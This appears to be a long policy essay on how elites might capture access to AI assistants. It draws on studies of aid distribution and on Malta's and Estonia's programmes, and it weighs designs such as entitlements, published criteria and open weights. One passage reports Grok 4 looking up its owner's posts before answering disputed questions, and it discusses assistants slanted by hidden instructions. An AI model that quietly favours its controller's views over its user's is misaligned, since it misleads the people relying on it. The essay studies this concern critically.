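*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. On average, those who rated "power centralization" gave it an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11 percent chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the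 experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only one risk, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen more often, by 26.8 percent.

The survey category behind the 18 percent figure also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the figure does not estimate the chance that a small group will take over a state. The survey's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or damage to democracy on a similar scale. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe from growing inequality alone, without anyone overthrowing an elected government. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not tested forecasts.

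## Which findings carry over to AI, and what do they predict?

Research on official discretion should carry over to AI fairly well, because an official who allots AI licences faces much the same temptations as one who allots food parcels. Estimates of the harm from capture are less transferable because they come from studies of food, cash and fertiliser, whereas people can also use AI agents against each other. The central government also has more at stake in AI than in distributing rice. Sharp and colleagues note that researchers have done little to measure how agents affect inequality, so predictions have to start from comparisons with older benefits.

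### Copying, rationing and noticing

A developer can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at almost no cost. Unlike giving a family a sack of maize, giving one more clinic the model doesn't leave less for anyone else. But the computers that run the model can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. In this respect an assistant is like an irrigation canal, where every farm may have a channel but the farms nearest the source can leave too little water for the rest.

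Computing power was already an issue in spring 2026, when the White House rejected Anthropic's proposal to add roughly 70 companies to the about 50 organisations with access to Mythos. Officials had security concerns, but they also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The NSA already had access, so new users might have slowed the government's own work.

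When computing power is scarce, elites can capture a larger share of use even if everyone has access, and counting accounts would not reveal the inequality. For example, a health ministry might give every clinic and hospital an account, but let hospitals in the capital use theirs all day while rural clinics reach their limit by ten in the morning.

People may also fail to notice that they have the worse service. A household that is due 20 kilograms of rice can weigh what the dealer hands over, but it has no such check on the quality of advice. In Project Deal, the experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, 28 people had the stronger agent in one mixed market and the weaker agent in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank the results, 17 preferred the stronger agent's and 11 preferred the weaker agent's, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

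Outsiders can, however, check an assistant more easily than they can check rice distribution. A researcher could open accounts in 20 districts, ask the same 500 questions from each and compare the answers within a day. This wouldn't work for models that only trusted partners can use.

### Local elites and the centre

A landowner in Maharashtra could discourage his labourers from taking government jobs, but he would find it much harder to stop them from asking an AI assistant on their phones about the minimum wage. He could still dismiss anyone who acted on the answer, so an assistant that reaches people directly protects their access to it better than their gains from it. Many people will also still get their best AI through an employer, school or ministry, which can favour some users just as a village committee can.

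A direct service can also weaken the local one. Mookherjee describes research on charities that opened health clinics in Uganda. Where the government already had health workers, some moved to the charities' clinics for higher pay, and infant mortality and general care got worse. Where there had been no government workers, care improved. Similarly, a ministry that offers farmers an assistant by phone might dismiss its human advisers, which would hurt farmers who can't use the phone service.

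Central politicians have often had aims other than getting a benefit to its intended recipients, contrary to what advocates of bypassing local elites usually assume. In Brazil between 2009 and 2016, grants to towns rose and fell as national ministries changed hands, depending on whether the minister's party also governed the town. After floods in West Bengal in 2013, the state's dominant party gave more public employment to areas it had narrowly won than to areas it had narrowly lost.

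With AI, the centre may want the benefit for itself. An intelligence agency may want a model's computing power, whereas a food ministry has no use for a village's maize. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the NSA was using Mythos while the White House was blocking companies that Anthropic had approved. Developers also have a reason to favour their largest customers, who bring in the most money. The evidence for central delivery is therefore the least safe to apply to AI, because it shows that central rules can beat local favouritism in distributing cash and rice, which the people writing the rules did not need.

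### What restrains the people in charge?

A village head has to live among the people he passes over, and may need their votes. National officials also face elections, but voters can't punish them for choosing the wrong trusted partners if nobody publishes who those partners are.

Customers can restrain a developer by leaving. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, on the day CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about access. The Next Web reported that the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Companies that couldn't get an American model could use Kimi K3 instead, although some would hesitate to defend a bank or power grid with a Chinese model.

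Repeated dealings may restrain the recipients more than they restrain the people in charge. Platteau and Gaspart's instalment plan struggled because everyone knew which payment was the last. Developers keep releasing new models, and nobody knows which will be the last, so the threat of exclusion from the next release remains credible. But officials and developers are the ones who can make that threat, and a partner that publicly complains about how they choose recipients could lose its own place.

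Some losses from unequal access are easy to reverse. Prices fall so quickly that someone who misses out on a model this year can probably afford an equally good one next year. The effects of other people's head start may last longer, for example if they used it to win a ten-year contract or steal a company's data.

Central control also makes mistakes affect more people, but it makes them quicker to correct. A dishonest chief harms one village, whereas Anthropic cut off every Fable user in the world after a single government order. They had the model back within three weeks, faster than any government could replace a thousand dishonest chiefs.

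### Sharing out 10,000 licences

Suppose a ministry has 10,000 licences for a capable assistant and 100,000 adults who could use one, and lets local officials choose. As in Indonesia, 15 percent of the adults belong to officials' families. They are 8 percentage points more likely than others to get a licence, the largest advantage that Alatas and colleagues found in any programme there. If *x* is an ordinary adult's chance, then

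85,000*x* + 15,000(*x* + 0.08) = 10,000, so *x* = 0.088.

An ordinary adult has an 8.8 percent chance of receiving a licence, and an elite adult has a 16.8 percent chance. Elites receive 2,520 licences, 1,020 more than the 1,500 they would get if every adult had the same chance. Ordinary people receive 7,480 instead of 8,500.

An eight-point advantage is proportionally larger here than in Indonesia, because the health insurance there covered 42 percent of households. The table shows how much the result depends on which finding is applied to AI.

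| Elite advantage | Elite adult's chance | Ordinary adult's chance | Licences to elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1,500 |
| 1.2 times as likely (Indonesian insurance, as a ratio) | 11.7% | 9.7% | 1,750 |
| 8 points more likely (Indonesian insurance, in points) | 16.8% | 8.8% | 2,520 |
| 4 times as likely (Ugandan farmers who knew only the agent) | 27.6% | 6.9% | 4,140 |

Officials' families had no advantage in getting Indonesia's conditional cash transfer, which reached about 12 percent of households, close to the 10 percent in this example. But this result may not carry over to AI licences, because officials' families couldn't easily pass as poor enough for the transfer, and people don't have to be poor to get an AI licence.

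If a licence is like food aid, diverting 1,020 licences to the elite does little harm. Indonesian officials' families were only 9 percent richer than others, so the average licence holder would be about 1 percent richer than under an even split. If each licence is worth $500 a year to its holder, capture moves $510,000 a year to the elite, but ordinary people still gain $3.74 million a year from the programme.

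The result is different if a licence is worth $500 only because it helps its holder win that much from people without one, through better bargains or more successful disputes. The licences then only move $5 million a year from the 90,000 adults without one to the 10,000 with one, and each adult without one loses about $56. Under an even split between elites and ordinary people, each group's gains would equal its losses. With capture, elites win $1.26 million and lose $0.69 million, so they gain $0.57 million overall and everyone else loses the same amount. Elites gain about as much from capture as in the previous case, but ordinary people as a group would now be better off if the ministry had never bought the licences.

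Real assistants do some of both. They can explain a prescription, which leaves nobody worse off, and they can haggle over prices. In Project Deal, goods sold for an average of $24.18 when the seller had the stronger agent and the buyer the weaker one, compared with $18.63 when both had the stronger agent. This gap is larger than Anthropic's estimates for identical items, so part of it probably reflects differences in the goods sold.

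A transfer of $0.57 million among 100,000 people is still modest, at about $38 a year for each elite adult. It becomes serious if the stakes are much higher, or if elites can use what they gain to get more licences. Suppose their advantage starts at 8 points and grows by half each year. By the fifth year they would hold about 6,660 of the 10,000 licences. The growth rate is invented, and the Indonesian studies can't be used to estimate a better one, because having health insurance doesn't help a family get more of it.

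### Unpublished criteria will favour the connected

When Pakistani politicians chose who received cash, households in the winning politicians' villages were three to five times as likely to benefit as other households. Trusted-partner programmes give officials similar freedom to choose who gets access to AI assistants, so organisations with ties to officials will probably get access more often than equally deserving organisations without them.

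The weakest assumption is that researchers can tell whether someone was favored for their ties or on merit. Nvidia staff attended the August meetings about the government's review framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the company's chief executive had met President Trump the week before. That could be a sign of influence, but any official planning to review AI models might want to consult the main maker of AI chips.

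To separate the two, researchers could adapt the equation Alatas and colleagues used for Indonesian households:

chance of access = *a* + *b* × connected + *c* × log(people protected) + an adjustment for the industry.

"Connected" is 1 for organisations with ties to officials and 0 for the rest. "People protected" is the number who depend on the organisation's software or services, and it replaces household consumption in the original. The estimate of *b* measures how much ties matter among organisations of similar importance. If it were close to zero in a large sample of applicants, the prediction would be wrong.

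The roughly 70 companies that the White House turned down could provide an early test of favouritism, since Anthropic had already judged all of them worth adding. More than 100 organisations were due to get Mythos 5 in late June. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which ones. With both lists, researchers could check whether political ties predicted which of the 70 gained access. If half of the 70 had ties and about half gained access, the success rates of companies with and without ties would have to differ by roughly 23 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The test could detect favouritism on Pakistan's scale but would probably miss an advantage of 8 points.

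### Equal entitlements will still leave capture at delivery

Elites can capture a benefit even after the government has fairly decided who should get it, as officials' families did in Indonesia. Dealers can also give people less than they are owed, even when nobody disputes their entitlement, as they did in Jharkhand.

The AI equivalent would be a programme that gives every school the same licence but allows some a stronger model, higher limits or faster help when something breaks. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking the use of agents by income and place, and comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks. Researchers could combine the two by running the same tasks through real accounts in rich and poor districts, at busy and quiet times of day. They should compare the service people receive rather than how much people benefit from it, since the Kenyan business owners got very different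 results from the same mentor.

This prediction assumes that somebody between the developer and the user can adjust the service. If a developer sends an identical assistant straight to every phone, there may be nobody who can take a share. The prediction would be wrong if programmes run through ministries or employers gave poor districts accounts that performed as well as those in rich districts.

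### Publicity without penalties will change little

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for publishing the government's review framework, which would help applicants understand how to qualify. Research on villages suggests that publication would do much less for unfairly rejected applicants unless they could appeal or officials risked a penalty.

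Informing people has worked better when they learned exactly what they were due, as with Indonesia's rice cards. Telling a clinic that it is entitled to five licences for a named model should therefore work better than reporting how many licences the ministry has issued.

A ministry could test this by randomly dividing its districts into three groups. In the first group, it would publish only the licence totals. In the second, it would also send each clinic a notice of what it was due. In the third, it would do both and add a complaints office that could move licences and discipline officials. After six months, researchers would count how many licences the intended clinics were using. If publishing the totals alone worked nearly as well as adding the complaints office, the prediction would be wrong.

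That could happen, because the fear of embarrassment sometimes changes behavior without any other penalty. Officers in Telangana delivered more cheques merely because their superiors would see the results. A developer that sells to the public may fear bad publicity even more than those officers feared looking bad to their superiors.

### Going around local intermediaries will strengthen the centre

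India's ruling party gained votes from benefits that people associated with the central government. Rulers can also bypass one level of government by creating another. Mookherjee cites research on Pakistan, where authoritarian national rulers set up local governments so they could distribute favours without going through regional leaders. An AI assistant that a government delivers directly to citizens should likewise strengthen whoever controls it, at the expense of employers, regional governments or local officials.

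The prediction depends on people having few alternatives. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that guarantees universal access through a single provider could lock people into that provider. Where several developers compete and good open-weight models are available, no single centre gains much power from bypassing a local official.

Researchers could measure this by asking former users of Fable, which was withdrawn in June, how soon they switched to another model and how much their work suffered. If most switched within days and their work suffered little, neither Anthropic nor the government had much power over them. To measure political gains, a government could introduce a public assistant to districts in random order. If the ruling party did no better at the next election in districts that already had the assistant, and users could easily switch, that would count strongly against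 the prediction.

### Competition will curb capture but may feed clientelism

Competition between developers should make it harder for elites to capture ordinary access, because customers whom one company treats badly can switch to another. Competition between politicians is less clearly helpful. When new boundaries in West Bengal moved some villages into more closely fought state constituencies, councils run by the state's governing party got more benefits for households, and councils run by its rival got fewer. Politicians in a close race might hand out free premium assistants along the same party lines.

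An assistant could also help a party find out whom to reward, since people's conversations with it would reveal far more about them than their attendance at rallies does.

This prediction is less firm than the others because theory and evidence conflict. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, clientelism is worse under a dominant party, whereas the studies from Pakistan and West Bengal suggest that close races make it worse. The prediction also assumes that losing a free assistant would matter to people, which is doubtful while good models are cheap.

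The prediction is that closer electoral competition shrinks the elite's advantage over ordinary households and widens the advantage of the governing party's supporters over equally poor opponents. To test it, researchers would need to measure both gaps in safe and closely fought districts. If both gaps are smaller in closely fought districts, competition has reduced capture without increasing clientelism. If the elite's advantage is the same in both kinds of district, competition hasn't reduced capture.

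### Complaints will be a poor guide to capture

Villagers in Sierra Leone respected their chiefs more where the chiefs had fewer rivals and people were worse off. Users of a slanted or inferior assistant may also be content, because they depend on it or can't tell that it works poorly for them. In Project Deal, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for a similar service, and people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair. A ministry that relied on complaints might therefore conclude that its worst-served districts were satisfied.

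This prediction assumes that people would still notice as little if more money were at stake. But tenants whose agents negotiated their rent might compare results with their neighbours.

An experiment could randomly give tenants a stronger or weaker agent for their next rent negotiation, without telling them which, and then let everyone switch agents for a small fee. If tenants with the weaker agent paid higher rents but were no more likely to switch, the prediction would hold. If they switched much more often, complaints and cancellations would be better evidence of capture than the prediction implies.

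## Which ways of distributing AI would resist capture?

Elites can capture AI only where somebody has the power to divert it. A government or developer could remove that power by giving everyone the same entitlement or by letting anyone download a model. It could also limit how that power is used, for example by publishing the criteria for who gets access. No design prevents every kind of capture. Malta and Estonia provide some early evidence on entitlements and schools, but for most other designs the closest evidence comes from programmes that distribute food, cash and fertiliser.

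### Malta offers everyone a subscription

In May 2026 Malta began offering premium AI subscriptions to everyone in its population aged 14 and over. According to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), people first take a free online course of about two hours, developed with the University of Malta, and then choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes the Copilot assistant. They need a Maltese electronic identity (e-ID) to register. According to OpenAI, Maltese citizens living abroad can also take part.

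A Maltese official can't favour relatives as a Malawian chief could, because anyone who finishes the course gets a subscription. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority runs the programme, and its terms in *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* also forbid people to sell their subscriptions or give them away, so a rich family can't collect its neighbours' accounts.

A programme with a limited number of places is easier to capture than one open to everyone. Malaysia will offer free subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). If more than 100,000 people want one, somebody has to choose among them. Even first come, first served favours those who hear about the offer early, so a lottery would be fairer.

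In Malta's first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished it, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, a minister told parliament, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who finished make up about 6 percent of Malta's residents. Completions fell from about 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to fewer than 1,000 a week afterwards. At the later pace, it would take about five more years for half of the residents to finish.

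The figures given to parliament don't break participants down by age, income or education, so it is unclear who is missing. The rules exclude children under 14 and people without an e-ID. About 18,000 people had applied but not finished, and some may have found the course too hard or lacked the time. Jharkhand's identity checks are a warning that small administrative hurdles can shut out the poorest, although losing access to a chatbot is much less serious than losing food.

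The programme may also mostly reach people who need it least. About 46.5 percent of Malta's population already used generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*. If most of the 32,000 people came from this group, the state has largely paid to upgrade existing users.

Powerful people could most easily profit through the contract. The government has refused to publish its agreement with OpenAI, calling it commercially sensitive, though the minister offered to show it confidentially to the opposition politician who had asked for it. At the retail price of $20 a month, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year. Malta presumably pays less, but the public can't tell whether it got a good deal without knowing the price.

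### When the free year ends

The first subscriptions will expire in May 2027, and the authority doesn't have to renew them. Its chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, told GovInsider that the government had not decided whether to fund a second year. Without that funding, people will have to pay about $240 a year or return to the free version.

Keeping the better assistant would then depend on income. Suppose 80 percent of the richer half of users pay to continue and only 20 percent of the poorer half do. Both halves started with equal access, but richer users would now be four times as likely to have it. Poorer users might lose little in absolute terms if prices keep falling, but they would still have a weaker assistant than the people they bargain with.

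OpenAI benefits if people keep using ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that deals like Malta's reach people who would never have bought a subscription but may become paying customers after using one. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* quotes the AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, who compares the deal to how cloud companies won their customers: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". The article argues that Malta can't easily switch supplier because it built its programme around one company's product.

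This overstates the government's dependence. Participants can choose Microsoft instead, and Seychell, the course's lead author, describes the course as vendor-agnostic in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme*. Malta could switch to a different subscription and keep the course.

Individual users may find switching harder. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, explains that customers who have adapted their data, routines and skills to one company's products face substantial switching costs. He adds that competing products may rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so choosing between them can offer less independence than it seems to.

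A government could reduce these problems by giving people a voucher to spend with any approved provider, and by requiring providers to let users take their past conversations elsewhere. It could also agree on the renewal price before the free period begins, because a ministry has much more bargaining power before 32,000 people rely on a product than a month before their subscriptions run out.

### Estonia's assistant for schools

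Estonia distributed AI through its schools instead of to the whole population. Its AI Leap programme began training teachers in autumn 2025 and giving students an assistant in late January 2026. Apolitical reports that the pilot year covered about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, and cost €4 million, split equally between the education ministry and private partners. That is about €160 per person, including training and research.

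The student assistant is a modified version of ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and tries to guide the student towards writing it. OpenAI can't train its models on the conversations. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, told GovInsider that the law treats them as private correspondence and that teachers can't read them without the student's consent (*Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*). Estonia also has a second supplier, Google.

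Many students haven't used it. By May the programme had invited 19,674 students, according to slides by the foundation that runs it (TI-Hüpe, 2026). Of these, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 used the assistant in a month, or 29 percent of those invited. In a survey of 182 students, average satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2. Students complained that it asked too many questions, and some said that ordinary ChatGPT was better.

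These students may have made little use of the public assistant because they had a free alternative that did their homework faster, and because they had only recently got access. Nobody captured the benefit from them, but a public assistant's protections help only people who use it, and between 64 and 90 percent of Estonian students were already using commercial tools for schoolwork before the programme.

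Vocational students had to wait a year. In Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), Visak said that heads of vocational schools had been good-naturedly annoyed with him for starting elsewhere, and that he knew of no vocational school that didn't want to join. He had earlier explained that the programme was easier to test in upper secondary schools because their curriculum is more flexible.

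The order of the rollout is poor evidence of favouritism, because Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) shows that the government planned from the start to add vocational schools in 2026. Still, if the assistant helps people learn, academic-track students got that help first. The second year's plan covers 38,000 students in new 10th grades and vocational schools.

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test whether the assistant improves learning. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, so it matters that Tartu leads the trial. Estonia has also published TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, an overview of an independent study of the programme's risks, including those from its technology partners.

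### Distribution through schools, employers and local councils

Estonia's entitlement still passes through intermediaries, so a student's experience depends partly on the school's principal. Principals lead the programme locally and answer for its results, and nine regional managers coordinate them, according to Euronews (2026). By May, 154 schools had signed an agreement for the teachers' version of ChatGPT, but only 130 had signed one for the student assistant. About two-thirds of the schools had active groups in which teachers learned about AI together.

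An Estonian principal has little opportunity to favour particular students, because every student in the eligible grades at a participating school gets an invitation. A hospital manager with 200 licences for 1,000 staff has to choose who gets them. She may know better than any ministry which wards would benefit most, but she can also give the licences to her friends and say that their work is more complex. A rule that every nurse on night shifts gets a licence would remove much of that opportunity, but it would also lose the benefit of her knowledge.

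Intermediaries are safer when they help people claim a benefit than when they decide who gets it. Before the national launch, Malta's digital authority worked with the Catholic Church's Pastoral Formation Institute to train older volunteers, who sat with parishioners and guided them through the online course. A volunteer might be more patient with a friend than a stranger, but can't give the friend the stranger's subscription. Brincat acknowledged that the sessions reached mainly Catholics and the elderly, and said the authority would extend them to local councils.

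Employers have more power than these volunteers. A worker may lose a good assistant along with her job, which gives her another reason not to complain about her boss. Marciniak also notes that workers may have no meaningful way to inspect or challenge a system their employer adopts. We know little about how employers ration their best assistants.

### Published criteria for restricted models

Entitlements don't help with models that developers or officials consider too dangerous to sell to everybody. Someone has to choose the first users of these models, and in 2026 US officials and developers chose them without publishing their criteria.

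They could instead adopt a rule like this. To qualify, an organisation must pass a security check and either maintain software on at least ten million devices or run a hospital, power grid or water system. If more organisations qualify than the developer has computing power for, a lottery chooses among them. The restriction ends after 60 days unless officials publish a reason to extend it. Rejected applicants get written reasons and can appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

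Such a rule would make favouritism easier to detect, since a rejected hospital could point to the criterion it met. The deadline would limit how much a favoured partner could gain. The lottery would also let researchers measure the value of early access by comparing winners with equally qualified losers.

Marciniak thinks private control over access threatens people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Published criteria and appeals address the opacity and the lack of review, but they don't make the provider easier to replace.

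Appeals would have to be fast. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 12 days, so an appeals office that took two weeks would have ruled after everyone had the model. It would be better to let organisations qualify in advance for all restricted models released in the next year, and to settle disputes before a model is released.

Pakistan's switch to a formula supports using such rules. But South India's drought declarations suggest that criteria officials can ignore are unlikely to make much difference.

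Powerful companies might also capture the process of writing the criteria. A requirement for an expensive security certificate could sound sensible in a meeting with large banks but exclude most rural hospitals. Even fairly written criteria will miss some deserving cases, such as a lone volunteer who maintains code that thousands of products depend on. Officials could reserve a few places for such exceptions and publish who got them. Attackers might also study the criteria to pose as a qualifying organisation, which makes the security check the hardest part to design.

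### Letting anyone download the model

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer choose who uses that model. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, every Fable user lost access overnight. People running a downloaded model would have kept access. The digital rights group Access Now argues in *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) that openness can give people more agency over AI.

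Few people can run a large model themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, over 60 times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most people would therefore use it through a company that hosts it. That is still safer than depending on the developer, because several companies can host the same model, and a customer unhappy with one can move to another without changing assistants. But all the hosts need chips and data centres, which a few companies control. During a shortage, those few companies might serve their largest customers first.

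Releasing one model openly also doesn't entitle anyone to the next. A developer may publish weights while it is trying to attract users, then stop once it has enough users. People who depend on its open models would keep the old one while paying customers got newer ones.

The main objection to open release is misuse. A developer can block a customer who is planning a cyberattack, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training. Defenders would also get no head start if the model were released openly right away.

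Delaying open release would solve part of this problem. The developer could first give the model to organisations that meet published criteria, then release the weights once they have repaired their software. This makes sense for flaws that someone can fix in a few weeks, but much less for a model that could help somebody design a dangerous virus, because months of warning might not be enough to protect people. The case for open release therefore depends on what the model can do.

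The short lag between open and closed models suggests that open release spreads abilities quickly, but it doesn't tell us who benefits.

### Public computing and publicly owned models

Governments can address the shortage of computing power by paying for some of the computing that people need. India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises AI chips for users such as startups and researchers. Marciniak argues that universities without large-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the best models. Free credits from cloud companies help, but they may steer researchers towards topics that suit those companies' platforms, and public computing would give researchers an alternative.

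It would also create a committee with something valuable to hand out. Like the members of Thailand's village credit committees, its members could justify almost any choice. They could describe their chosen applicant as needy, promising or strategically important.

Counting recipients could conceal elite capture. Suppose a programme gives 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to one well-connected company and 20 each to 300 universities and small firms. It could truthfully report that more than 99 percent of recipients were universities and small firms, although one company got 40 percent of the chips.

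India's programme shows that a government can subsidise computing on a national scale, but not that the subsidy reaches the right people. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many chip-hours each recipient got and, as with trusted partners, have data on rejected applicants and ties to officials. They would also need a clear definition of the intended recipients, because if the government wants to build a national AI company, it may have meant to concentrate chips on one firm.

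Partial subsidies favour those who can afford the rest, as Tanzania's fertiliser vouchers probably did. If a government pays 40 percent of computing costs, a startup with investors can easily find the other 60 percent, but a provincial college may not be able to. Free computing time for small projects would suit the college better.

A publicly owned model would go further, but training one of the most capable models is expensive. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* cites an estimate that Google spent $650 million to train Gemini, when the cost of training the most advanced models was doubling every six months. A government could save most of that money by hosting an open-weight model. Either way, citizens would depend less on a foreign company and more on their own ministers, who could slow the service in opposition districts or influence its answers.

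### A duty to serve customers equally

The same article summarises a study in which Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for the most advanced models could become extremely concentrated because computing and data cost so much. As AI becomes more like an essential service such as electricity, they want rules to stop private monopolies from arbitrarily deciding who gets access. They also want competition authorities to scrutinise AI companies' mergers with their suppliers or with companies that use AI in consumer products.

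A dominant developer that also owns a legal-services firm could give its own lawyers the best model and sell rival firms a slower one. A non-discrimination duty would require it to offer every firm the same model, speed and price, and a regulator could check by running the same tasks through different firms' accounts.

Pricing would be harder to regulate. If a bank pays $15 a month for each of 10,000 subscriptions and a legal-aid office pays $20 for each of five, the difference might be favouritism or an ordinary bulk discount. A regulator could allow only discounts that reflect lower costs, but it would have to rely mostly on the developer to learn what those costs are.

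Equal treatment also doesn't make a service affordable or available. A duty to treat existing customers equally would not have required utilities to build power lines to the American farms that lacked electricity in 1930. A government would need to either require companies to extend the service or pay for the extension itself.

The duty also wouldn't protect anyone from a government order like the one that cut off Fable's users. Developers would still need the right to refuse dangerous customers, and a dishonest company could use safety as a pretext for refusing a rival.

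Korinek and Vipra warn that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to shape regulation for their own benefit. Such a company might accept a duty to serve everyone in exchange for rules that keep out competitors. Even if a single provider treated every customer fairly, society would remain vulnerable to its errors and to attacks on it, a danger Korinek and Vipra also identify.

The duty may have little effect at present, because several developers compete and open-weight models are only months behind, so no single company clearly dominates ordinary uses. A regulator could instead apply the duty to cloud computing, where a few companies control most of the supply, or write the rules now and use them only if one developer pulls ahead. The comparison with electricity suggests how such a duty could work, but it isn't evidence about whether the duty would prevent capture of AI.

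### The six designs side by side

These designs can complement each other. For example, a government could give people vouchers to use with any provider, and host an open-weight model for those who can't pay once their vouchers run out.

The evidence is too thin to rank these ways of distributing AI, so the order of the rows below is not a ranking. Malta's figures cover less than six months and count completed courses and subscriptions, not benefits. Estonia's figures measure use, and the trial that would measure learning has not yet produced an answer.

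| Design | Capture it prevents | Capture it leaves possible | Nearest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal entitlement | Officials choosing favoured recipients | A poor deal with the supplier; unequal access after the free period | Malta: about 6% of residents in under six months, with no breakdown of who is missing | Recurring fees, or loss of access |
| Employers, schools or local governments | Favouritism by national officials in choosing individuals | Favouritism by managers and principals | Estonia's schools; village studies; little on employers | Uneven service; dependence on the institution |
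| Published criteria, time limits and appeals | Unexplained choices; long head starts for favoured partners | Biased criteria; officials who ignore them | Pakistan's cash formula; no test with AI | Missed cases; attackers who pose as qualified |
| Open-weight release | Exclusion or withdrawal by the developer | Unequal computing power; an end to future releases | Short lag behind closed models; little on who benefits | Misuse that nobody can recall |
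| Public computing or models | Exclusion by private suppliers | Favouritism in allocations; political control | Thai credit and Tanzanian vouchers; India's programme needs a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants | Public money; keeping up with the best models |
| Non-discrimination duty | Arbitrary refusal or worse terms from a dominant company | Unaffordable prices; government bans; capture of the regulator | Comparison with electricity; no test with AI | Complex regulation; possible protection of a monopoly |

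## Who could hold the controllers of AI to account?

An assistant that reaches everyone can still put somebody else's interests ahead of its user's. In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about disputed subjects such as the war in Gaza. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this behavior and thought it was probably unintended. xAI said that the model had no opinions and looked for what the company or Musk had said to match it. The company then changed the model's instructions.

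Users caught this because Grok displayed its searches. If xAI had trained the same preference into the model, users would have had no searches to see.

Several parties can slant an assistant before a user types anything. The developer trains it, and a business or ministry that offers it to the public gives it standing instructions, which users usually can't read. A government can pressure either of them. Officials wanted "alignment" with US interests from Fable 5, which could mean stopping foreign hackers, something few users would mind, or slanting answers about trade policy.

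### When factories pay their own auditors

Outsiders could inspect AI companies, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly inspection can work when the company pays the inspector. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports.

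Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. An honest auditor would have charged more and reported results less favorable to the factory.

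The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

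Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as meeting the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

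The factories also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that each would be weak alone. A factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements. Repeating the measurements does little good if the auditor must be lenient to get the next contract.

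### The White House accord

Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Each promised internal controls on what its models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everything (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

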